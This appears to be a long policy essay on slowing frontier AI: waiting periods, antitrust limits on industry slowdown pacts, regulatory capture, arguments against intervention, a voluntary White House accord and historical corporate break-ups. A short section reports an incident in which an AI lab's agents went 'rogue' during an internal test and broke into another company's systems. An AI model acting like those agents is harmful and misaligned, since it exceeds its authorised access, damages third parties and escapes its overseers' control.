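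The table shows the greatest possible effect. In practice, the lab's engineers and its older models would keep working during the wait. If they worked at half the speed that the new model allows, they would do 45 days' worth of research in the 90 days, and the cycle would be 225 days instead of 270. The number of generations would then fall by only a fifth. If the older models were almost as good at research as the new one, the wait would barely reduce the number of generations.

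Labs could also exploit the definition. Amodei would apply the wait to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a lab might make ten small improvements instead of one large one and argue that none was significant.

Lifland and his colleagues modelled the effect of a wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In their median estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively. The model depends on uncertain guesses about how much AI speeds up research, and Lifland stresses that the range of results is wide. Still, even people who like the idea don't expect a wait of the proposed length to delay automation much.

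Anthropic's six-week delay gains even less. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety work isn't good enough by January. The company says it has meanwhile found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

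But smaller experiments continued, and Lifland estimates from his model that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 18,000 repairs may well be worth more than the lost time if they make the weights harder to steal.

### When competitors agree to slow down

If three labs agreed not to release a new model before June, their subscribers would keep paying for the old ones, and no lab could win customers by releasing early. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to hold back a product closely resembles a deal to limit production. A good motive may not make the deal legal, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

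A lab may still slow down on its own, its competitors may separately decide to do the same, and all of them may obey a law that slows the whole group. The legal risk comes from agreeing among themselves to slow down. This is awkward for Amodei, who wants companies to start setting standards together while Congress works on a law.

He has asked for an antitrust waiver, which would give competitors legal permission to make such agreements. PYMNTS reports that he wants a narrow waiver covering joint safety measures, and that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies fear even this would strengthen the largest firms. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the industry's request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The breadth matters because labs could share a list of security flaws without knowing one another's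 release dates, but they could hardly coordinate a slowdown without discussing them.

OpenAI sees no need for a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, and he compared this to cooperation between airlines. The comparison works for sharing information about accidents but less well for a slowdown, because airlines' cooperation on safety doesn't involve agreeing to sell fewer seats.

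Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said the same day that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought the companies were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers, which he said "sure sounds like moat digging." NDTV Profit, which carried Bloomberg's report of both remarks, also describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Adam Schiff (D-California) that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data.

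The Banks–Schiff bill would therefore help labs warn one another, but as described it would not let them agree on a common pace. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. Public reports don't show that Congress had passed it by early December 2026.

Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, concerns alleged harm to people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC15 Arizona. As far as public reports show, no court had ruled on it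 by early December.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove a deal. Chief executives who say publicly that everyone should slow down aren't necessarily committing to do so, and Anthropic kept announcing more powerful models after September. Lehane's account of weeks of talks is more useful to the plaintiffs, but companies can talk about safety without agreeing to delay a product. Even a weak case may do some harm, because it gives every lab's lawyers a reason to keep engineers out of such talks.

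### Would the rules protect the companies that asked for them?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its rules to serve itself instead of the public. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but it doesn't reject cooperation on safety, and it proposes a way to structure the talks until Washington has better leadership. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose the industry's "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. UA.News cites a related argument from Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, that a slowdown would spare the labs some of the rapidly rising cost of each new model.

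The proposed rules differ in how much they would help the largest labs. Risk assessments and audits cost about the same for a rich company as for a poor one. If they cost $100 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend about 0.15% of its recent annualised revenue on them, while a new lab with revenue of $200 million would spend half of its revenue. Requiring them would therefore favour the incumbents unless the government paid for some of the work.

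The waiting period would work against the leading labs, because it would apply to them first, while a lab a few months behind could use its newest model at once and catch up. Capability thresholds would also let competitors close the gap, but would protect the leaders from being overtaken. The waiver is the most suspicious proposal, since only the companies in the talks could shape the agreement, and a pact on timing would protect all of them from one another. Ferguson and Hanley and Rao are therefore attacking the weakest part of the plan, which Congress could reject while still passing the waiting period.

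Hot Air instead claims that Anthropic's investors, founders and friends control the organisations that would do the auditing. That is a sweeping claim. A government could reduce the danger of such control fairly cheaply by choosing and paying the evaluators itself and excluding anyone who has recently taken money from a lab.

The companies answer that the rules would exempt small developers. Amodei would regulate only companies at or near the frontier, and in 2023 OpenAI said that companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold should not need licences or audits. Amodei also makes two proposals that a company hoping for lenient treatment from a single regulator would be unlikely to make. He wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter, and he would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they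 had obeyed the rules.

His opponents have some evidence. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, and one of the company's main lobbyists then promised changes, including to the section on whether federal law would override state law. The economist Alex Tabarrok still doubts the charge of capture. According to UA.News, he thinks capture usually takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas AI policy is a public fight in which many voters distrust the industry.

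Tabarrok is probably right about the headline rules, which are widely watched. But Amodei would let a regulator decide how close to the frontier a company must be before the rules apply. If the regulator set the threshold low, start-ups and developers of open models would need the same auditors as Anthropic. The big labs could argue their case in technical consultations that few voters hear about.

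## The case for leaving the industry as it is

Someone who expects the big labs to win those technical arguments may prefer no regulator for the labs to influence. Others oppose intervention because they expect AI to do a great deal of good soon, or because they trust governments even less than they trust companies. Most of these opponents still want AI to be subject to law. They would leave it to the courts, the police and the agencies that already oversee medicine, banking and other industries, and give nobody new power over what a lab may train.

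### The people who would have to wait

Delaying AI also delays whatever AI would have produced. Suppose a future model would help researchers find a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year. If a law delays the model, and therefore the drug, by two years, 200,000 people will die whom the drug would have saved. No one could identify these people, so no one would campaign for them, and their deaths would get less news coverage than deaths in an AI accident.

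The argument applies to income as well. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to economic growth, a one-year delay leaves incomes about 0.5% lower than they would have been, every year for as long as the boost lasts. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, that is $150 billion a year. (The growth figure is invented, like the drug.)

An American pause in AI development may also weaken computer security. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that governments face constant cyberattacks and need American labs to stay ahead in finding and fixing weaknesses. Chinese hackers have already used an openly available AI model to break into Taiwanese government websites, and they would still have that model during a pause.

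People who want a halt can do similar arithmetic. If a delay causes a million deaths and the catastrophe it guards against would kill eight billion people, the delay saves lives on average as long as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. People who take Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% seriously will think that reduction is easy to achieve, but the argument won't persuade those who consider his estimate a guess. It therefore depends heavily on whether the forecasts of catastrophe are reliable.

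A better reply is that a halt on training would not take away existing models. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a plan that they and more than 20 other researchers published in October 2026. For perhaps ten years, chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and would instead produce "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Doctors and scientists could keep using today's AI, and would lose only the improvements the labs would otherwise have made. Those improvements might be enormous after ten years, so the reply is much stronger for a short delay.

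Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that slower development would lead to faster progress in the long run. This could be true if haste caused an accident that led to a long shutdown. But the September incident at OpenAI stopped training for only 11 days, a much shorter delay than most pacing laws would cause.

### What AI has delivered so far

The best evidence that delay is harmful comes from mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts claiming to settle 377 open questions, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*. Zvi's *AI #189* counts 90 of the top 500 open problems among them and gives an average of about three hours of heavy computing per question. A month later, his *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic has since cut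 the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A checked proof is hard to fake, although people still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

OpenAI's results came from a model it had not released, so an earlier halt would probably have delayed them. But the results have not yet cured anyone or raised many people's incomes, and it can take decades for people to find a use for pure mathematics.

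Effects on the wider economy are harder to find. The Mint column reports that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and can so far use only modest capabilities. The columnist's bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer. Zvi reports that purchases made by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, but from such a tiny base that they don't yet affect the overall economy.

Earlier studies also found or predicted small economic effects. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours, though users reported saving about 3% of their time. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Both studies predate capable agents,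 so they may be a poor guide to AI's effects in 2027.

If Acemoglu is right, a one-year delay in the example above would cost about $20 billion a year instead of $150 billion. Small effects also weaken the warnings of mass unemployment in Sanders's data-centre bill. An opponent of regulation can't easily use the Danish study to dismiss fears about jobs and then claim that a short pause would be very expensive. The opponent could consistently expect small effects now and huge benefits later, but then huge disruption later is plausible too.

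### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful case against drastic measures. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argue that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

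One argument for leaving the industry as it is depends on the delay between an invention and its widespread use. Factory owners took decades to reorganize their buildings and work to suit electric motors. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model has to test it, train the staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Because this work is slow, a more capable model changes society gradually, and people can notice and fix problems along the way.

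Defenders of the current industry also doubt that a lab can prevent misuse through the model alone. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, compare a model that no one can misuse to a computer that no one can use for bad things. A request to write a polite email about an unpaid invoice may come from an accountant or a fraudster, and the model often can't distinguish them. On this view, defences make more sense where the harm would occur, in email filters and bank checks. *Freedom First*, from the libertarian group The Advocates, also points out that fraud, consumer protection and civil rights laws already cover deception, manipulation and discrimination by AI.

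Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts of extinction too unreliable to guide policy, because putting a number on speculation makes it look like measurement. They are also sceptical about AI self-improvement. In two case studies they published in August 2026, AI agents did the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and labs have since released better models.

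The pair oppose a halt, but unlike people who simply want the state to stay out, they want ordinary government to become more competent. In an essay from May, introduced by the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they set out the downsides of extraordinary measures, but they also write that "getting our policy act together is hard, but important".

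### Did the Hugging Face attack refute them?

Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, which runs to August 2026, includes none on the attack. Other commentators have tried to explain it in similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociology of disasters, where it means a failure to be expected in any complicated system. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, agrees that the attack should worry security managers, but not for the reasons OpenAI gave.

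This argument has some merit. A second piece from the same think tank, *On the Loose* (2026), calls the agents an early case of AI "going rogue" but notes that they never copied themselves out of OpenAI's data centres. Their weights stayed on machines that OpenAI controlled, so the company could still switch the agents off. Better test environments, closer monitoring and a bill for the damage might be an adequate response to such a failure.

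Slow adoption, such as the years a hospital needs to adopt a model, protects people from harms that come through widespread use, but it does much less against a model that acts on its own inside a lab. The agents in the attack broke into another company without needing customers, training courses or a product launch. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that the attack was bound to happen and exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy (Toner, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*).

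Liability has a similar weakness. A court can make OpenAI pay Hugging Face, and the prospect of paying gives every lab a reason to be careful. But liability can't compensate victims if a disaster bankrupts the lab, and it can't compensate the people a disaster kills.

Timing is another problem for anyone who wants to deal with harms as they appear. *Radical Optionality* argues that within ten years AI might cause a change as large as the industrial revolution, and that governments must start building the institutions to deal with it before the capabilities arrive, because this takes years. You can accept this and still oppose a halt, because governments can hire experts and build testing centres without stopping anyone from training a model. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be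 true, but the reasons for its popularity don't affect whether it is true.

### Jensen Huang's zero

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, distinguishes between faults that have happened and predictions of doom, according to Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*, a Vietnamese report of his appearance in Los Angeles on 14 September. He argues that engineers can trace a real fault to its cause, fix it and prevent a repeat with sealed test environments and independent checks, much like financial audits. Predictions of doom, he said, have no scientific basis and shouldn't paralyse an industry.

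He cited earlier forecasts as failures, including predictions that AI would replace radiologists and would soon write 90% of software. The second example is now weaker, because Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software.

He also described recursive self-improvement as combining familiar methods such as trial-and-error learning and training on AI-generated data. He said labs keep it separate from their products, which go through strict checks before release. That offers little reassurance, because the July attack by OpenAI's agents happened during an internal test.

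A few days later Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. In August he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The two statements may be compatible. In *AI #188*, Zvi thinks that Huang sees safety as an engineering problem the labs will solve, and that he becomes much stricter when he imagines they can't.

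Huang has called predictions of doom hurtful (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*), and he suspects the lab leaders who make them of "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He has an obvious ulterior reason himself, because Nvidia earns most of its money from data centres. Saying the risk is zero is also a prediction, and anyone who thinks the risk can't be estimated well enough to justify a law can't rule it out either.

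### Powers that outlast their purpose

A person can believe that AI is dangerous and still not want the government to control it. A new agency acquires staff, a budget and companies that profit from its rules, which make it hard to abolish. Its powers also pass to every later president, including ones its founders would not have trusted. Advocates of leaving the industry alone, such as Adam Thierer, also fear for free speech, especially if officials have to approve AI outputs in advance. This is a serious objection to requiring approval for what a chatbot writes, but a much weaker one to testing whether a model can help design a virus.

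*Reason* uses Facebook, which some politicians wanted to treat as a public utility in the 2010s, as a warning. The share of American teenagers using it then fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022, and in 2025 a court found that the government had failed to prove a monopoly. On this view, regulating Facebook as a utility might have made its dominance permanent. The example is imperfect, since many of those teenagers were using Instagram, which has the same owner.

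A stronger, more recent case involves a rule meant to prevent cyberattacks. Before July, the Trump administration had required labs to limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Because of those limits, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and had to turn to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

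Supporters of intervention can answer that inaction may be irreversible too. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Congress can at least write a law to expire on a fixed date, and courts can review what officials do under it.

They can also point out that governments interfere without new laws. In November Huang resigned after reports about his private life raised national security concerns. Trump publicly called for his return, and the next day Nvidia's board, which had heard from senior officials, voted unanimously to reinstate him (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. No statute governed the president's influence over the choice of chief executive, and nobody could appeal. People who fear abuse of power may be safer with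 a narrow law than with informal pressure from a president.

### What the Trump administration wants

Trump publicly sides with the industry's defenders, as he did at the United Nations. Soha reports that he phoned Huang while Huang was on stage on 14 September and called the campaign against data centres a harmful hoax. He also said that AI would not take over the world and that whoever wins the AI race wins everything.

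His policy has been less consistent. The limits on hacking abilities were a real restriction, which the Washington Free Beacon describes as a swing away from his earlier hands-off approach. So the administration opposes a general slowdown but will restrict a particular capability when it is alarmed enough.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, two of the three largest cloud companies, attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

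The accord is one page long. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists what each company agreed to:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

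The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open the possibility that the steps will one day become law, but for now they are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but no court can enforce them. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. It also contains no request for companies to slow down.

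For two months the accord had little visible effect. Then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will introduce controls that keep its models out of other people's systems. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls are to be in place, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

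Defenders of the industry can fairly cite this as progress without a statute, and the dates make it possible to check whether the companies keep their word. An outside auditor with enough access might have found the flaws in OpenAI's test environment before July. But the accord doesn't specify what happens if an auditor finds a dangerous flaw and the board decides to proceed.

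## What earlier break-ups and state takeovers achieved

Supporters of breaking up AI companies cite Standard Oil and the Bell telephone company, and opponents of public control cite the years when the American government ran atomic energy. The table compares six attempts to divide or open up a dominant company with two state takeovers.

| Case | What the government wanted | Who decided | How long it took |
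|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | To end the control over oil transport that shut out rivals | Federal courts | 4½ years (1906–1911) |
| Bell System patents | More competition in telephone equipment | The Justice Department and the company, in a settlement | 7 years (1949–1956) |
| Bell System division | Access to local telephone lines for rivals | The Justice Department and the company, in a settlement | 9 years (1974–1984) |
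| IG Farben | To end the company's military and political power | The Allied powers occupying Germany | 7 years (1945–1952) |
| Microsoft | More competition in PC software | Federal courts, which ordered a split and then reversed it | 3 years (1998–2001) |
| Google search | More competition in internet search | Federal courts, which refused to make Google sell Chrome | 5 years (2020–2025), with appeals continuing |
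| Railways | To move troops and supplies in the First World War | The president, using a power from Congress | Days (December 1917) |
| Atomic energy | To keep the technology secret and under civilian control | Congress | About a year (1945–1946) |

Governments took over industries much faster than they broke up companies, partly because of war and partly because they did not have to prove that the owners had done anything wrong. If the Justice Department had sued OpenAI when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the case had taken as long as the second Bell case, the break-up would take effect in early 2032.

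### Standard Oil

In the 1870s and 1880s Standard Oil gained control over the transport of American oil, through its own pipelines and through contracts with railways that excluded its competitors. Even a refiner with a good refinery couldn't compete without a way to ship its oil. A federal court concluded that this control had "the purpose of excluding others from the trade" and ordered the company to be split into 34 parts. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 1911. Standard's shareholders received shares in the successor companies, so the break-up took away the company's control of the industry without confiscating anyone's wealth.

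Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, also examined this older case. They compared patent counts in oil-related and neighbouring fields. The two had moved together since 1895, but from 1913 oil patents rose relative to the others, by an average of 14.9% (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 24.6%).

This estimate may be too high. Early patent records seldom name the owner, so Watzinger and Schnitzer counted a field as oil-related if the word "oil" appeared in an owner's name or a patent's title between 1931 and 1940. Fields that still had oil patents twenty years after the break-up were more likely to have grown, so the method might show some increase even if the break-up had no effect. Car ownership was also rising fast after 1911, which gave inventors another reason to work on oil.

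Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, found that the break-up of Standard Oil had no discernible effect on prices or output. Standard's monopoly was already in decline when the court ruled. The company had built its power in Pennsylvania and Ohio, and by the early 1900s new companies were pumping oil in Texas, Oklahoma and California.

In AI, chips and cloud computing are the nearest equivalent to Standard Oil's pipelines. Standard used its pipelines to keep competitors out, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft have supplied OpenAI and Anthropic with computing power and money. A court would need evidence that they had also shut out other labs.

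### Bell's patents

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) headed the Bell System, which provided most of the country's local and long-distance telephone service. It made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric, and ran Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor. The government sued in 1949 to open the equipment market to competitors. Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T remained intact but had to license all its existing patents free of charge and limit its business to telecommunications.

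Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting new citations of Bell's patents. Inventors must cite the earlier patents their work builds on, so these citations show how much other people were using Bell's ideas. This follow-on innovation increased over the next five years, but in fields outside telecommunications.

The decree did much less for the market it was supposed to open. A competitor could now use Bell's patents to build a telephone switch, but the obvious customers were Bell's own telephone companies, which bought from Western Electric. In 1974 Western Electric still had 82% of the American equipment market.

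A similar order against an AI lab might make it share its training methods or publish its model weights. Start-ups would gain a great deal, probably in businesses the lab had never thought of entering. The order would also carry a greater risk of misuse than any other remedy in this history. Published weights are ready to run and can't be recalled, whereas a company with a licence to make transistors still had to build a factory.

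### The division of the Bell System

By 1974 the Bell System employed a million people. Its revenue equalled 1.7% of American GDP, compared with 1.3% for Apple and 0.9% for Alphabet in 2020. (Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, multiplied by four, comes to roughly 1.5%, though Nvidia sells worldwide and Bell sold only at home.)

Competitors had complained for years that Bell wouldn't connect their equipment or their long-distance calls to its local lines. The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974, and the trial began in 1981. William Baxter, the official in charge, resisted pressure to settle from the Defense Department and the rest of the Reagan administration, and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. They became seven independent regional companies, the "Baby Bells", on 1 January 1984. The Baby Bells had to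 give every long-distance company equal access to their lines and were not allowed to make equipment.

The equipment market opened quickly. In 1982 the Bell companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric, and by 1986 that share had fallen to 58%. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

To measure the effect on innovation, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared fields within each of 75 branches of technology, setting those in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 against those with fewer. Patenting in the two groups followed the same trend until 1982. After that, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the trend in the other fields, with a confidence interval of 7% to 31%. This came to 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all American patents.

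Other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, which suggests that they were inventing more, not only filing more patents. Companies sometimes file more patents without inventing more, especially when they face new competitors or when the law changes, and Congress had created a new patent court in 1982. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents, which were affected by separate legal and regulatory changes around 1981, the effect fell only to 16%.

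Many people had feared that the break-up would harm Bell Laboratories. The study estimated that Bell's successors filed 107 fewer patents a year, or 24% fewer, than Bell would have filed if it had stayed whole. It based this estimate on a weighted mixture of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, whose patenting had tracked Bell's before the break-up. This result is less secure than the 19% because IBM made up almost half of the mixture, and the government dropped a separate monopoly case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, which may have changed IBM's patenting. For the patents that other inventors cite most, the study used a different mixture, mainly General Motors, DuPont and Kodak, and found that Bell's successors filed about 16 more a year than Bell would have.

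Bell's dominance had also let it hold inventions back. An engineer at Bell Laboratories built an answering machine in 1934, and the company kept it secret because it thought people might make fewer calls if they feared being recorded. An AI lab without rivals could likewise hold back a dangerous model without falling behind, which someone who wants AI to slow down might see as an advantage. But Bell was protecting its revenue, and a lab with the same motive would release a dangerous model that sold well.

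Watzinger and Schnitzer say it is an open question whether the Bell case is a model for today's technology companies. They think a break-up is promising where a company controls something its competitors can't do without, uses it to exclude them, and has competitors ready to enter. AI has plenty of such competitors, but it is harder to find a company that controls such a bottleneck. Bell had over 85% of local telephone service, while the largest cloud company has 26% of its market. TSMC's chip factories are closer to a true bottleneck, but TSMC doesn't train models and is in Taiwan. The Bell evidence therefore gives some support to separating cloud computing from AI models, but very little to splitting one lab into two.

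The AT&T break-up is also a warning for people who fear losing to China. Opening a market to new suppliers lets in foreign ones too unless the law keeps them out, and the Baby Bells were free to buy foreign equipment. America had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978, but by 1988 it had a $2.6 billion deficit. The study doesn't estimate how much of this change the break-up caused, and the dollar and foreign competition would have affected the trade balance anyway.

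### IG Farben

The chemical company IG Farben is a better comparison for splitting a lab, because the Allies divided its research between competing companies. Their reasons for breaking it up were also closer to today's fears about AI. IG Farben was the largest chemical company in the world and produced 5.8% of all patents by German inventors. It made much of Germany's synthetic fuel and rubber during the Second World War, and it was deeply involved in the Auschwitz concentration camp. According to Müller's *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy*, the Americans wanted to divide it into many companies to establish a democratic state that domestic business could not control. West German officials and business leaders resisted.

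In 1952 the Allies split IG Farben into three large successors, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, and about a dozen smaller ones. The split mostly followed the borders of the Allies' occupation zones, which helps researchers study its effects. If the Allies had divided the company according to which technologies were promising, researchers could not tell whether later progress came from the break-up or from how promising the technologies already were.

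Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, calculated how much the split of IG Farben would have reduced concentration in each chemical technology if it had happened before the war. The split created several competitors in technologies that had been spread across several zones, but changed little in those located almost entirely in one. Patenting in the two groups followed parallel paths until 1952, then rose strongly and persistently in the technologies where the break-up had created more competition. German companies that had never belonged to IG Farben produced most of the increase. Average patent quality fell at first but recovered within a few years. Ederer (2021) adds in slides on the paper, *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"*, that new suppliers entered the market and prices fell.

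The successors also patented more, unlike in the Bell case. All three invested in plastics and synthetic fibres, often with different methods and products. Poege thinks the wider increase came mainly from other companies learning from the successors' inventions, and less from direct competition for customers.

AI researchers learn from one another's work at least as quickly as chemists did, because many publish and many change employers. If a government split a large lab into three, the new labs might together explore more ideas than the original had, and every other lab could build on the results. That would increase competition but work against the goal of slowing frontier AI development.

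Patent counts can't show whether the break-up achieved the Allies' political aim. West Germany remained a democracy, but its new constitution, the foreign troops stationed there and the economic boom could also explain that. The way the decision was made is even harder to copy, because the Allies, as occupiers, could overrule German officials and business leaders, and no American government has that kind of authority over Google.

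### The argument that break-ups mostly fail

Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, examined 336 civil monopolisation cases from 1890 to 1996 that the government had won or settled. Of these, 95 led to structural remedies such as break-ups. In most of those 95, the defendants had gained their power through mergers or conspiracy. He found only four or five in which the government had restructured a single company that had grown by itself. This matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic also grew mainly by building their own products.

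Crandall studied nine important cases closely and found very little evidence that break-ups had increased competition, raised output or lowered prices. One was the Paramount case, in which the big film studios had to give up their cinemas. He found no discernible effect on the number of films, and thinks ticket prices may have risen.

He makes an exception for Bell but calls the division "overkill". In his view, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephones, could have got the same result with a rule that gave all long-distance companies equal access to local lines. He also points to the burden of supervising the split. The companies asked the court for 35 to 40 exemptions a year, and by 1993 pending requests had been waiting about four years on average. Congress ended the arrangement in 1996.

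Of Crandall's examples, IBM is the most relevant to AI. The government sued it in 1969 for monopolising computers and dropped the case in 1982, by which time IBM no longer sold any of the products it had offered when the case began. AI products change much faster than mainframe computers did. A judge deciding in 2032 how to separate ChatGPT from the rest of OpenAI might be ruling on something that nobody used any more. The ownership of chip factories and data centres changes more slowly, so a case about those is more likely to still be relevant when it ends.

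His argument about the FCC is weaker. By his own account, the FCC lost control of the opening of the long-distance market in the 1970s, tried to keep a new competitor out, and then failed to make Bell connect its rivals properly. Watzinger and Schnitzer say the FCC had tried every rule at its disposal for more than 60 years. The equal-access rule might have worked under a better regulator, but the Justice Department had to deal with the FCC as it was.

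Crandall was a consultant to Microsoft while it was fighting its own break-up. He discloses this, and it doesn't make him wrong. He also concedes that the data are limited for cases 50 to 90 years old, so in several of them he has shown only that the benefits are unproven, not that there were none. He measures output and prices, while Watzinger and Schnitzer count patents. Patents may matter more in an industry where the product keeps changing, but they don't measure whether telephone bills fell.

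Crandall reached an equally gloomy verdict on the obvious alternative to break-ups, rules about a company's behaviour. *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2002), which he wrote with Kenneth Elzinga, reviewed ten cases that ended in such rules. Some of the rules did nothing except cost money, and others probably harmed consumers. Together, the two papers are an argument against most monopoly cases, and someone who accepts them has no more reason to favour equal-access duties for cloud companies than to favour forcing the sale of their cloud businesses.

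Even the economists who found large benefits warn that a break-up can be enormously expensive and is justified only if the benefits are substantial and no cheaper measure would achieve them (*When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T*, their 2023 ProMarket summary of the Bell research).

### Microsoft and Google

In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies for monopolising PC software, one for the Windows operating system and one for applications such as Office. A year later the appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but it overturned the break-up order, partly because Jackson had not held a proper hearing on the remedy. The Justice Department then stopped seeking a split and settled for limits on Microsoft's conduct. The case shows that a government can prove a company illegally protected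 its monopoly and still fail to break it up, but it provides no evidence of what a break-up would have achieved.

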